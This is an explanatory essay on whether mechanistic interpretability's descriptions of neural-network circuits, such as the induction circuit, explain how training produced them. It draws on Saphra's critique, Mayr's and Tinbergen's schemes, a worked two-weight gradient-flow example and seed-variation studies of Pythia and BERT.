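# Whether describing a neural network's circuits explains how those circuits arose

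## What is a circuit, and what does its description leave unsaid?

A circuit is a set of components and connections in a neural network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers study circuits in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a trained network's internal parts produce its behaviour. This work is needed because engineers specify how a network is to learn, but the learning procedure then sets millions or billions of numbers that no person chose. To find out what those numbers do, researchers pick one behaviour, such as completing a phrase that occurred earlier in a text, locate the components responsible, and describe how they work together.

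Researchers have described several circuits in detail, but they disagree about how much such descriptions explain. A description may show how a network completes a repeated phrase without explaining why the network has that circuit. Some researchers argue that only a study of training can explain why. Judging the dispute requires some knowledge of how training works and how researchers establish that a circuit exists.

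### Weights, training and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. An input passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds numbers according to its weights. The intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input, but the weights stay fixed after training, so we can take them as given when describing the network mechanistically. Such a description covers which components compute what and how they combine to produce a behaviour.

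Training sets the weights. It requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs on its data. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the piece that in fact came next. The usual way to bring the loss down is gradient descent. At each step a program computes the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights along which the loss rises fastest, and shifts all the weights a little the opposite way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the rule in this form:

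θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The rule has no term for a circuit. Any organisation in the finished network came from repeating this update many times, on a particular dataset and from a particular starting point.

Simon and colleagues stress that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. They think the process is hard to understand because the weights interact with one another in very high dimensions and the data have no simple summary. A complete log of a training run would therefore not explain how the data, objective, architecture, starting weights and optimiser led to a given structure, because someone would still have to find out which of the logged events mattered.

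Training starts from random weights. The random seed is the number that determines those weights and other random choices, such as the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed start from different weights and may end with different ones. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Most work on circuits uses only the last checkpoint of a single run.

### The residual stream, attention heads and features

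The circuits discussed here are mostly in transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token's position, called the residual stream. The stream starts as a code for the token, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own but keeps what one layer adds available to later layers unless one of them removes it. Because the stream is a plain sum, a researcher can separate it into each component's contribution.

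Attention heads move information from one position to another. For position i, a head adds to the stream the quantity

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the content of the stream at position j, W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. The head computes these shares by comparing a "query" vector from position i with a "key" vector from each position j up to and including i; the better the match, the larger the share. The formula splits the head's work into two separable parts. A settles where the information comes from, and W settles what the head takes from there and how it affects the prediction. Transformers also contain blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each position on its own. Elhage and colleagues left these out of the small models they analysed and called the omission a major weakness of their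 work.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as any geometric structure in the activations, such as a direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and affects the behaviour connected with it. It defines a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph whose nodes are features or components such as attention heads, and whose edges are the routes information takes between them. The vocabulary is looser than these definitions suggest. Simon and colleagues point out that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description.

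### The induction circuit

The most studied circuit in language models completes repeated patterns. Elhage and colleagues found it in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and it consists of two heads working in sequence. Take the input

A 7 B 4 A

and suppose the model has to predict what comes next. If the pattern repeats, the answer is 7.

In the first layer, a previous-token head copies some information about each token into the next position. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, A, and compares it with keys that carry that information.

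| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes there | Match with the query "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful, since no token comes before | no |
| 2 | 7 | "A came before" | yes |
| 3 | B | "7 came before" | no |
| 4 | 4 | "B came before" | no |
| 5 | A | "4 came before" | no |

The match falls on position 2, so the induction head attends to the 7 there, not to the earlier A as newcomers often assume. Its matrix W then copies the 7 by turning the information "this token is 7" into a higher score for 7 as the next token. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* states the general rule. Given tokens x₁ to xⱼ, the circuit finds a token xᵢ₊₁ whose predecessor xᵢ equals xⱼ and raises the score of xᵢ₊₁.

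A model with one layer cannot do this, because the induction head needs another head's output to find its match. The one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined do copy earlier tokens, but only where ordinary statistics about neighbouring words make the copy plausible. Induction works whatever A and 7 are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this property in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* to test for induction heads in larger models. They fed each model a sequence of random tokens, which memorised word statistics cannot help predict, and then repeated the sequence. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that following token's probability.

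Their definition is based on behaviour, because tracing the wiring through the weights becomes much harder once a model has many layers and MLPs. So the meaning of "induction head" depends somewhat on the model. In a two-layer model it refers to wiring that researchers have traced through the weights, and in a large model it refers to a head that passes the repetition test and probably has similar wiring.

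### Testing a circuit claim

A neat story about two heads could be wrong, and attention patterns that look meaningful may have little to do with the model's output. Researchers therefore derive predictions from the proposed circuit and interfere with the network to see whether they hold. The simplest interference is ablation, which means switching off a component's output or replacing it with something uninformative such as its average. A more selective method, activation patching, takes the replacement from a run on a different input. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a set of components S as

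effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M is some measure of the behaviour.

For the example above, M could be the model's score for 7 minus its score for 4. Changing the first token gives the input C 7 B 4 A, which has no earlier A, so the previous-token head writes "C came before" at position 2. If the account of the circuit is right, inserting that one output into the run on the original input should destroy the match and remove most of the preference for 7. If M were 6 in the normal run and 1 after the patch, the effect would be 5. In the reverse experiment, inserting "A came before" at position 2 of the altered input should restore the preference for 7, even though no A precedes the 7 in the text. Neither result would follow from a looser account such as "the model tends to repeat itself".

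A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour gets worse when researchers remove the circuit, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when they replace everything outside it. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits seldom meet both conditions while staying small, and a typical one accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. This is partly due to redundancy. When several components can do the same job, switching one off may change very little, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

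The evidence about the induction circuit is strong in small models and weaker in large ones. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. They wanted to show that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They rate their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models, where they acknowledge that something else could produce the correlation. This weakness in the evidence about what induction heads do is separate from the question of how they arose.

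### What the finished circuit does not settle

The description of the induction circuit gives the heads that take part, what each computes, how they connect, and the inputs on which the circuit has something to copy. That is enough to explain why the two-layer model raised the score of 7 on this input, and to predict what will happen when the input changes or a head is removed.

Yet this description leaves several obvious questions about the two heads unanswered. It shows that two heads wired in this way complete the pattern, but not that other arrangements would have failed to produce the same outputs, or that training had to produce this one. It also doesn't show when the circuit formed. Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning appears abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, but a reader of the circuit could not work out that timing from the final weights.

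One induction head with one previous-token head would be enough for A 7 B 4 A, but trained models have several heads that pass the test, and according to course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, their number rises markedly during the same window. Describing each head repeats the same description without explaining why there are more than the task needs. The description also leaves out the role of the training data. Text that repeats itself presumably played a part, but the two heads don't show how much repetition was needed, what kind, or whether different data would have produced a different mechanism.

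The Bau Lab organizes its teaching around this gap. Its students spend eight weeks analysing a concept in a fully trained model. That analysis does not show whether the circuit emerged suddenly or gradually, which components came first, or whether the circuit is a natural solution or a coincidental one, and the students turn to these questions next.

### "Interpretability creationism"

Naomi Saphra, who has worked for years on how language models change during training, criticizes interpretation methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it got there in her 2023 Gradient essay, *Interpretability Creationism*. Her opening example is the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans thought a bird that fed a cuckoo's chick was a gracious host. Closer observation of the nest would not have corrected them, and they understood that the bird was being tricked only after studying how brood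 parasites evolved. Saphra grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution, but she thinks that in both cases it is hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis without knowing the history.

Saphra also takes from biology a list of ways in which a structure can mislead. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and left over from something that was useful earlier in training. It may depend on structures that had to come first, as a complex eye depends on light sensing. It may have lost out to a competitor, as sight does in animals that rely on smell, or it may be a side effect with no function at all. Saphra finds vestigial structures plausible in language models because early and late training differ so much. A model behaves much like a table of short word sequences at first, and more linguistic patterns come later.

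One of her examples comes from her own work. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers many times with different seeds, and the finished models fell into clusters that behaved differently on new data. The runs might have become trapped in separate regions of the loss surface, or one cluster might have held slower runs that would move to the better cluster with more training. Both explanations fit the finished models, but comparing several checkpoints could distinguish them. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others did cross over.

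Saphra therefore proposes that anyone who analyses a property of a trained model should repeat the analysis at several intermediate checkpoints and see whether the interpretation still makes sense. According to the essay, this takes very little extra work, which is fair for the model families it names, because their checkpoints are public, but not for the largest commercial models. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, even when they give some access to a model's internals, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still.

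In the essay, Saphra also concedes that a causal claim requires an intervention, not just observation of training, and that some claims don't require studying training at all. People knew that hearts pump blood long before they knew about evolution. Similarly, a static analysis can show that a neuron responds to a certain property or that a model retains a certain kind of information. The account of the induction circuit's two heads goes further, because it covers both what they do together and the model's reliance on them. Saphra worries that testing such claims by intervention pushes the network into states that don't occur in normal use, where it may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the proposed mechanism. This worry has little force for a two-layer model, where researchers can read the wiring from the weights and it agrees with the ablations, but more for a large model, where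 they rely mainly on behaviour and correlation.

Two papers from 2026 repeat Saphra's complaint about the field. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call most mechanistic interpretability "fundamentally descriptive". Simon and colleagues, who approach the subject from the mathematical theory of learning, find that it has generally put describing mechanisms ahead of explaining how and why they form, though they name work on induction heads among the exceptions. The three judgements are not independent, since Saphra is a coauthor of the paper by Biderman and colleagues, and Simon and colleagues cite her and use the same comparison with evolution. The complaint is probably still right about how researchers have spent their time. Whether it is also a criticism depends on what one wanted explained, because a description of the two heads does explain why the model, given A 7 B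 4 A, favours 7.

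## What kind of "why" does a description of a mechanism answer?

Someone who asks why a language model has an induction circuit might be asking any of four questions. The first is why the model gives a certain output, such as why it favours 7 after A 7 B 4 A. The second is what one component contributes, such as what would go wrong without the previous-token head. The third is how the circuit developed from random weights, and the fourth is why training produced this circuit rather than another that would also have lowered the loss.

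People confuse these questions because "why does this circuit exist?" can express any of them, and because every answer involves the same two heads. But each question needs different evidence. Researchers can patch activations in the finished model to find out why it favours 7 and what the previous-token head contributes. To find out how the circuit developed, they need checkpoints. To find out why training favoured the circuit, they also need to know what else training could have produced, which they can't learn from a single run, however closely they watch it.

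### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists have long separated similar questions. In "Cause and effect in biology" (1961), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate from ultimate causes. A proximate cause acts on the organism directly, as when the length of the day changes a bird's hormone level. Ultimate causes are evolutionary. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*, Mayr described them as "causes that have a history", built into the organism over thousands of generations of natural selection. He held that the two kinds of cause answer different questions and are not alternatives. For example, tracing the hormone's role doesn't refute the claim that birds breeding at the right season left more offspring. *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, a reassessment fifty years later, describes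 Mayr's view as still widely accepted.

In one respect, training is more like the growth and learning of a single animal, which biologists commonly count as proximate causes, than like evolution. A training run changes one network, which has no offspring, while natural selection works through differences in how many offspring the members of a population leave. This weakens the case for saying that a circuit description gives the proximate causes of a model's behaviour and training supplies the ultimate ones, a division that Saphra's comparison between gradient descent and evolution points towards.

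### Tinbergen's four questions

Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding ethology, the study of animal behaviour, used a finer division. He asked separately about the mechanism that produces a behaviour, its development in the individual, its function (how it helps the animal survive and reproduce) and its evolutionary history. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the point with birdsong. One can correctly explain a song by what the bird learned or by how its species evolved, but a complete understanding takes both.

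Textbooks often combine the two schemes by classing mechanism and development as proximate causes, and function and evolution as ultimate ones. Conley (2020), in *Mayr and Tinbergen*, rejects this reading. Conley thinks Mayr wanted to show that evolutionary biology does not reduce to physics or to other parts of biology, and that his two kinds of cause mark two scientifically respectable ways to talk about purpose. An organism may act towards an end because it is carrying out a programme, or it may suit its surroundings because selection shaped it. Conley also denies that Mayr wanted to keep proximate causes out of evolutionary explanations. *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes*, on the website Niche Construction, argues instead that Mayr insisted on a strict separation and that this did harm.

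The dispute over whether Mayr's proximate causes include development matters when his terms are applied to neural networks. If development counts as proximate, so does the whole training run, and the term no longer distinguishes how a finished circuit works from how it arose. If only immediate influences count, training is not proximate, and without a population it is not ultimate either. Tinbergen's questions are safer to use because they separate mechanism from development.

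Rahwan and colleagues borrowed Tinbergen's questions when they proposed a science that would study machines much as ethologists study animals. The table below shows their version beside Tinbergen's and adds the nearest question about an induction circuit.

| Question | About birdsong | About a machine, following Rahwan and colleagues | About an induction circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What triggers the song and produces it? | How does a poker program represent the game and evaluate its options? | Why does the model favour 7? |
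| Development | How did this bird come to sing it? | Which design choices, training data and experience gave the machine its behaviour? | How did the two heads form during training? |
| Function | How does singing help the bird survive and reproduce? | Why do people keep and copy this machine? | No close match |
| Evolution | How did song arise among the bird's ancestors? | Which earlier designs and habits does the machine build on? | Why did engineers give the model attention heads at all? |

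Under this scheme, interpretability belongs to mechanism. The learning rate, the network's wiring and the choice of dataset belong to development, and so would an account of a circuit's origin. Rahwan and colleagues thought in 2019 that computer scientists had learned a good deal about mechanism and development but had neglected function and evolution. Saphra's complaint is narrower and doesn't contradict this, because engineers knew much about how training choices affect a network's behaviour but little about how particular circuits form.

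Two of the questions about circuits don't fit the scheme well. The first is what a single head contributes to its own network. Rahwan and colleagues use "function" to mean the success of whole machines among the people who build and use them, as when a trading firm copies a rival's algorithm. The second is why training favoured one circuit over another. It has no row either, because it is partly about development and partly about whatever advantage the circuit had.

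According to Boise State University's *Updating Tinbergen*, Bergman and Beehner argued in 2021 that Tinbergen never intended the two-by-two grid that students usually learn. They arrange mechanism, development and evolution by time scale, and they treat current function as a consequence. Likewise, when an induction head lowers a model's loss today, that is a consequence of the model having the head. That effect could help explain why the head exists only if a similar effect earlier in training strengthened or preserved it. This is close to what philosophers mean when they define functions as selected effects.

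### Parts and histories

The distinction between etiological and constitutive explanations, from the philosophy of science, fits circuits better than either biological scheme. Thompson (2021) sets it out for neuroscientists in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, drawing on the philosophers Wesley Salmon and Carl Craver. An etiological explanation traces the causal processes that led to something, as when a doctor explains a case of flu by citing a virus. A constitutive explanation describes a thing's parts, what they do, and how they interact to make up the phenomenon.

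Salmon's example is the destruction of Hiroshima. Explaining it requires describing both the chain reaction inside the bomb (the constitutive part) and how a crew flew the bomb to the city and dropped it (the etiological part). A physicist could know everything about the chain reaction without knowing why the bomb went off over Hiroshima.

Constitutive explanations usually describe a mechanism. In an influential account from 2000, Machamer, Darden and Craver identify a mechanism by its entities (its parts), its activities (what those parts do to bring about change), and the conditions under which it starts and stops. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) recommends this account for explainable AI, the wider effort to make automated decisions understandable. The induction circuit fits the account easily. Its entities are the two heads and the residual stream, and its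 activities are comparing, attending and copying. It starts with an input and stops with a score for each possible next token.

In explaining how an image-recognition network works, Rabiza lists the values of its parameters among the starting conditions, which must hold before the mechanism runs. That is a good place to begin if one wants to know how the network recognises a face, but it leaves the origin of those values outside the explanation.

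A circuit description can still look etiological, because it traces a sequence of causes from the input to the output. Thompson addresses this with a useful distinction that philosophers draw between two kinds of etiological mechanism. Structural mechanisms set up the conditions for something to happen, and triggering mechanisms set it off. Learning puts a network into a state in which a particular image will produce recognition, and the image is the trigger. A circuit description follows the effects of the trigger through a network that learning has already shaped, so it can be causal without explaining how the circuits arose.

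Learning can also have a constitutive explanation. One can describe how the loss, the gradient and the update rule work together in a single training step, just as one can describe how two attention heads work together in a single prediction. Thompson notes that recognising something and learning to recognise it may be separate phenomena, each with its own mechanism. But describing one training step does not explain how thousands of steps led to an induction head.

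Describing what a component contributes is closest to a third approach that Thompson discusses, the philosopher Robert Cummins's functional analysis. Cummins compares a complex capacity to an assembly line, which can make a product because each station does a simpler task and the tasks occur in a certain order. The claim that the previous-token head supplies information that the induction head uses is an analysis of this kind. Philosophers who favour mechanisms regard such analyses as incomplete until someone finds the parts that carry out each task. Researchers have found those parts for the induction circuit in two-layer models, so their analysis meets both standards, and it would do so even if someone had set the weights by hand.

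### Why this and not that?

Many why-questions contain an unstated comparison. "Why does the model favour 7?" may mean "why 7 and not 4?" or "why 7 and not some word that is common in English?" Philosophers call an explanation contrastive if it answers a question of the form "why P and not Q?" A good contrastive explanation gives a difference that explains why P happened instead of Q.

The model predicts 7 rather than 4 because only the 7 followed an earlier A. The circuit description shows how this difference leads to a difference in scores, so it fully answers the question. Now suppose the model has circuit P, but another arrangement of heads, Q, would have produced the same outputs. How well P works can't explain why the model has P rather than Q, because Q would have worked equally well. The explanation has to come from the starting weights, the order of events in training, or something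 that made Q harder to reach.

Thompson thinks every why-question should come with a scope, the set of systems the answer should apply to. One may ask why a particular two-layer model has its induction head where it does, or why transformers trained on text have induction heads at all. The random seed may be most of the answer to the first question but irrelevant to the second. People who disagree over whether training history matters are sometimes just asking questions with different scopes.

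### A network with two weights

A very small network shows how far these questions can come apart. It has two weights, a and b. It multiplies its input x by a and then multiplies the result by b, so its output is

y = a·b·x

Its task is to return the input unchanged, y = x, which it does exactly when ab = 1. A suitable loss is

L = ½(1 − ab)²

This is zero when ab = 1 and grows as the product moves away from 1. To keep the mathematics simple, imagine gradient descent with steps so small that the weights change smoothly, an idealisation called gradient flow. Each weight then moves downhill at a rate equal to the slope of the loss in its direction. With a′ and b′ for the two rates of change, this gives

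a′ = b(1 − ab)

b′ = a(1 − ab)

Both weights stop moving when ab reaches 1. Now consider the quantity a² − b². Its rate of change is

2aa′ − 2bb′ = 2ab(1 − ab) − 2ab(1 − ab) = 0

So a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout training, however much a and b themselves change. Call that value c. At the end b = 1/a, and substituting this into a² − b² = c gives

a² = (c + √(c² + 4)) / 2

When a + b is positive at the start, a is the positive root, and the starting weights determine the final ones.

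| Start (a, b) | ab at the start | a² − b² throughout | End (a, b) | ab at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) | 1 |
| (2.5, 1.5) | 3.75 | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.24 | (1.06, 0.94) | 1 |

Different training histories can produce the same weights. The networks that start at (2, 0) and (2.5, 1.5) finish with identical weights, but the first initially returned 0 for every input, and training raised its product to 1. The second initially multiplied every input by 3.75, and training lowered its product to 1. The network that starts at (0.5, 0.1) ends up computing the same function with different weights, so networks can also differ in their final weights when their functions are the same.

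"It multiplies its input by ab, and ab = 1" fully explains why any of these networks returns 3 when given 3, and it is enough to predict the output for every other input. But it does not specify which pair of weights the network has. It seems right that a proper mechanistic description would list both weights, which would distinguish (2.06, 0.49) from (1.06, 0.94). That longer description would still be identical for the networks that started at (2, 0) and (2.5, 1.5), so it could not show how their histories differed.

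One can recover some of the network's history from its final weights. Given (2.06, 0.49), one can work out that the starting weights must have satisfied a² − b² = 4, up to rounding. This requires the two equations for a′ and b′, which describe how the network learned and play no part in how it now turns 3 into 3.

Ablation also shows what b contributes but not how b came to have its value. If someone sets b to zero, the output becomes 0 for every input, so the network depends on b. This is true whether b grew from 0 or shrank from 1.5.

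The explanation also depends on which outcomes are being contrasted. The task explains why ab ended at 1 and not 2, since all three starts lead to 1. The loss is zero at both (2.06, 0.49) and (1.06, 0.94), so the starting weights, not the task, explain why the weights ended at the first point and not the second.

Making one weight larger and the other smaller by the same factor never changes the output, but which pair the network has matters to anyone who plans to modify or retrain it. If b increases by 0.1, the multiplier increases by about 0.21 in the network with weights (2.06, 0.49), but by only 0.11 in the one with weights (1.06, 0.94). The two networks also learn at different speeds, because the product ab changes at a rate of a² + b² times its distance from the target. If the task changed to y = 2x, the first network would start adapting more than twice as fast as the second.

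The dependence on the start is also fragile, since a minor change to the objective can almost remove it. Ordinary gradient descent takes steps of a definite size, and each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(1 − ab)², where η is the learning rate. From (2, 0) with η = 0.1, the first step reduces it from 4 to 3.96. Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights, has a much bigger effect because it shrinks a² − b² towards zero. With a small penalty, all three networks would eventually finish very close to (1, 1). One could then explain the end without knowing the start, by showing that many different starts lead to it. This would be an equilibrium explanation.

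### Where interpretability researchers place their own work

Writers on mechanistic interpretability mostly claim to offer constitutive explanations, though they seldom use the term. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the most explicit definition, which has four conditions. An explanation must be model-level, so it concerns the network itself and not the larger product with its tools and prompting strategies. It must be ontic, so it refers to things that are really in the network and not just to convenient idealisations. It must also be causal-mechanistic, describing step by step and without gaps how components interact, and it must be falsifiable.

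They sum up the causal-mechanistic condition with a phrase from Bechtel and Abrahamsen, "explaining why by explaining how". Describing how a model works is a good way to explain why it gave an output, but no account of how the finished network multiplies explains why it has the weights (2.06, 0.49) and not others.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts match the model's own at each layer. This test is stricter than comparing outputs, and it can distinguish the two end states of the two-weight network, whose outputs never differ. For an input of 1, the intermediate value is 2.06 in one end state and 1.06 in the other, so an explanation that is faithful to one is unfaithful to the other. Yet the networks that started at (2, 0) and (2.5, 1.5) agree on every activation, so an explanation can be completely faithful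 to both without containing anything about their training.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with telic ones, which appeal to a purpose, and nomological ones, which appeal to a general law. Explaining the final weights by the conservation of a² − b² looks nomological. They also discuss Varma and colleagues' explanation of a delayed jump in a network's performance, which proposes that training favours circuits that produce strong outputs from small weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this explanation is not ontic, because it rests on a hypothesised measure of efficiency. This is debatable, since the size of a circuit's weights seems as real as an attention pattern. But if they are right, a well-known attempt to explain why training favours one circuit over another falls outside mechanistic interpretability by definition.

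They acknowledge limits to the explanations they define. What counts as a good explanation depends on the concepts and aims of the person who wants it, and describing a model may not explain the behaviour of a system built around it. Low-level findings may also be hard to turn into higher-level ones. They do not list training history among these limits, even though they begin by saying that neural networks are grown rather than built. Perhaps they regard it as a separate subject, which would be consistent with their definition.

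In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) agree that the field seeks mechanistic explanations, which describe how entities and activities are organised to produce a phenomenon. But they doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms, as ion channels sit inside neurons, and the most useful level depends on the goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

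This pluralism should make it easier to accept that different questions need different explanations. But moving to a lower level doesn't necessarily bring a researcher closer to a circuit's origin. A researcher can go from the induction circuit to its two heads, then to the individual entries of their matrices. Each step answers another question about how the circuit works, but all the answers concern the same checkpoint.

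Rabiza discusses a 2021 study in which Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI examined a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They set out to turn the circuit into an explicit algorithm and then rebuild that algorithm from scratch in a new network. Rebuilding a circuit is a good test of whether one understands how it works. Rabiza points out that the original emerged in training, while people designed the copy. To the extent that the copy succeeds, one description of how a circuit works fits two circuits with different origins.

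### Looking for understanding in the training code

Lillicrap and Kording argue for nearly the opposite emphasis in their 2019 paper *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?*. They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They conclude that such networks are far easier to understand through their code, which specifies the architecture, objective and learning rule, than through the resulting connections and responses. Their main interest is the brain, and they conjecture that its rules of development and learning may likewise be easier to understand than what those rules produce.

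As Thompson explains it, Lillicrap and Kording's argument relies on the view that any meaningful understanding of a network must contain no more information than a person can take in, such as a textbook's worth. Nobody can think about the interactions of 100 trillion synapses at once, so they think science shouldn't aim for that.

The two-weight network lends them some support. The equations for a′ and b′ take up two lines and cover every possible starting point, whereas a list of final weights would never be complete. The equations also explain why networks that start with the same a² − b², and with a + b of the same sign, end with the same weights. One could inspect many finished networks without discovering this pattern.

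But the equations don't give a particular network's final weights without its starting weights. For a large model, those 100 lines of code leave out even more, because they don't include the training data, which presumably have a great deal to do with which circuits a language model forms. Explaining how the circuits arose requires the data and the starting weights as well as the code, which makes the explanation less compact.

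Thompson objects that Lillicrap and Kording seem to care about whether people can grasp a theory, whereas she thinks the main goal of science is to understand phenomena. A true explanation may be complicated, and a theory that baffles today's scientists may become manageable as they develop better tools. She reads their paper as advice about which questions are easiest to answer, and groups it with other etiological work that explains intelligent behaviour by architectures, objectives and learning rules. On that reading, Lillicrap and Kording have shown at most that the answers to constitutive questions may be very long, not that the questions are bad.

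Even this depends on how far trained networks can be summarised. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new data. They call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", and they think mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless if it were false. The induction circuit is some evidence for it, since a few sentences describe the circuit. Lillicrap and Kording could answer that one circuit is a small part of a network and that the rest may be harder to summarise, which nobody can currently rule out. Still, the training code for a transformer contains no mention of induction heads, and Elhage and colleagues found the circuit by examining trained models.

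## Could training have produced a different circuit?

Elhage and colleagues could describe the induction circuit without knowing whether training might have produced something else. This is the starting point for an argument that a circuit description never explains why the circuit exists:

1. The same training setup (architecture, data and objective) can produce different internal structures.
2. A description of one of those structures does not mention what led training to it.
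3. So the description cannot explain why the network has this structure and not another.

This is the argument from contingency, because it treats the circuit as one possible result among several.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute, because a complete and correct description of the two-weight network fitted two different training histories. The conclusion also follows, as long as training could have produced the other structure. If it couldn't, the answer to "why P and not Q?" is that Q was impossible, and one may be able to learn that from the architecture alone. For example, a one-layer transformer lacks an induction circuit whatever its random seed. So the argument depends mostly on premise 1, which researchers can test by training the same network many times.

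### When are two circuits different?

Premise 1 is trivially true in one sense. The heads in a layer all read the same residual stream and add their outputs to it, so swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer doesn't change what the network computes. A layer with 16 heads therefore has 16! (about 21 trillion) equivalent orderings. Whether the induction head is number 3 or number 11 in its layer depends on the random starting weights and is of no scientific interest.

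The choice of layer matters more, since a head can use only the output of earlier layers. Two networks might also combine their heads into different algorithms, or follow different rules and so give different answers to unfamiliar inputs. Premise 1 could hold for one of these differences and fail for another.

### The same job, one layer later

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the attention heads that help a language model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" (food) and "friendly lamb" (an animal). They used Pythia, a family of open models with 154 published checkpoints per model. For 504 pairs of sentences, they measured the distance between the model's internal representations of the ambiguous word, and tested how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. Distances from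 the smallest model, Pythia-14M (14 million weights), accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 60 per cent for the best of the larger models.

In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended from "lamb" to the word before it, and their attention grew during training at about the time the model's performance improved. Rivière and Trott disabled these heads by zeroing the matrices that control their attention. The model then lost about 21 percentage points more of its original performance than when they disabled two other heads in that layer. The effect was around thirty times smaller in Pythia-410M, which has many more heads that could do overlapping work.

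They then examined nine runs of Pythia-14M with different seeds. In every run, the largest rise in attention to the disambiguating word came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, out of 143,000. But the most attentive head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

Rivière and Trott suggest that different mechanisms may support the same ability, noting that biological neural circuits can also produce nearly identical activity from different parameters. That may be too strong a claim for these runs. They did the ablations only on the main releases, not on the nine seeds, so they know where the most attentive head is in each run but not how much it contributes. A head that does the same work one layer later is also still using the same algorithm. And one of the two heads in the main model mostly attends to the previous word, since it attended to "of" when Rivière and Trott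 changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb". It isn't surprising that such a simple head could form in either of two layers.

### Different rules from the same data

The evidence that training can lead to different strategies comes from experiments that measure behaviour more closely than wiring. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes the text classifiers in Saphra's essay. All of them began as the same copy of BERT, an older language model that researchers adapt to particular tasks by further training, called fine-tuning. There were 100 models for MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence implies another, 100 for QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, and 48 for CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is acceptable English. In the first two groups, the seed set the starting weights of a small new output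 layer and the order of the data. In the third, only the order differed.

To find out whether two finished models A and B had reached the same region of the loss surface, Juneja and colleagues mixed their weights:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, this traces a straight line from B to A. The two models share a basin if the loss stays low along the line, and a barrier separates them if it rises in between. For example, if both models have a loss of 0.5 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.8, the barrier is 0.3 high. Two networks that differ only in the numbering of their neurons could also show a barrier, so Juneja and colleagues looked for a renumbering that would line the models up better, but found none.

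The models fell into clusters with low barriers inside each cluster and higher ones between them:

| Task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary examples, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | Misleading word overlap, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | Ordinary examples, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | Reordered words, F1 score | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Sentences from familiar sources, correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 |
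| CoLA | Sentences from new sources, correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 |

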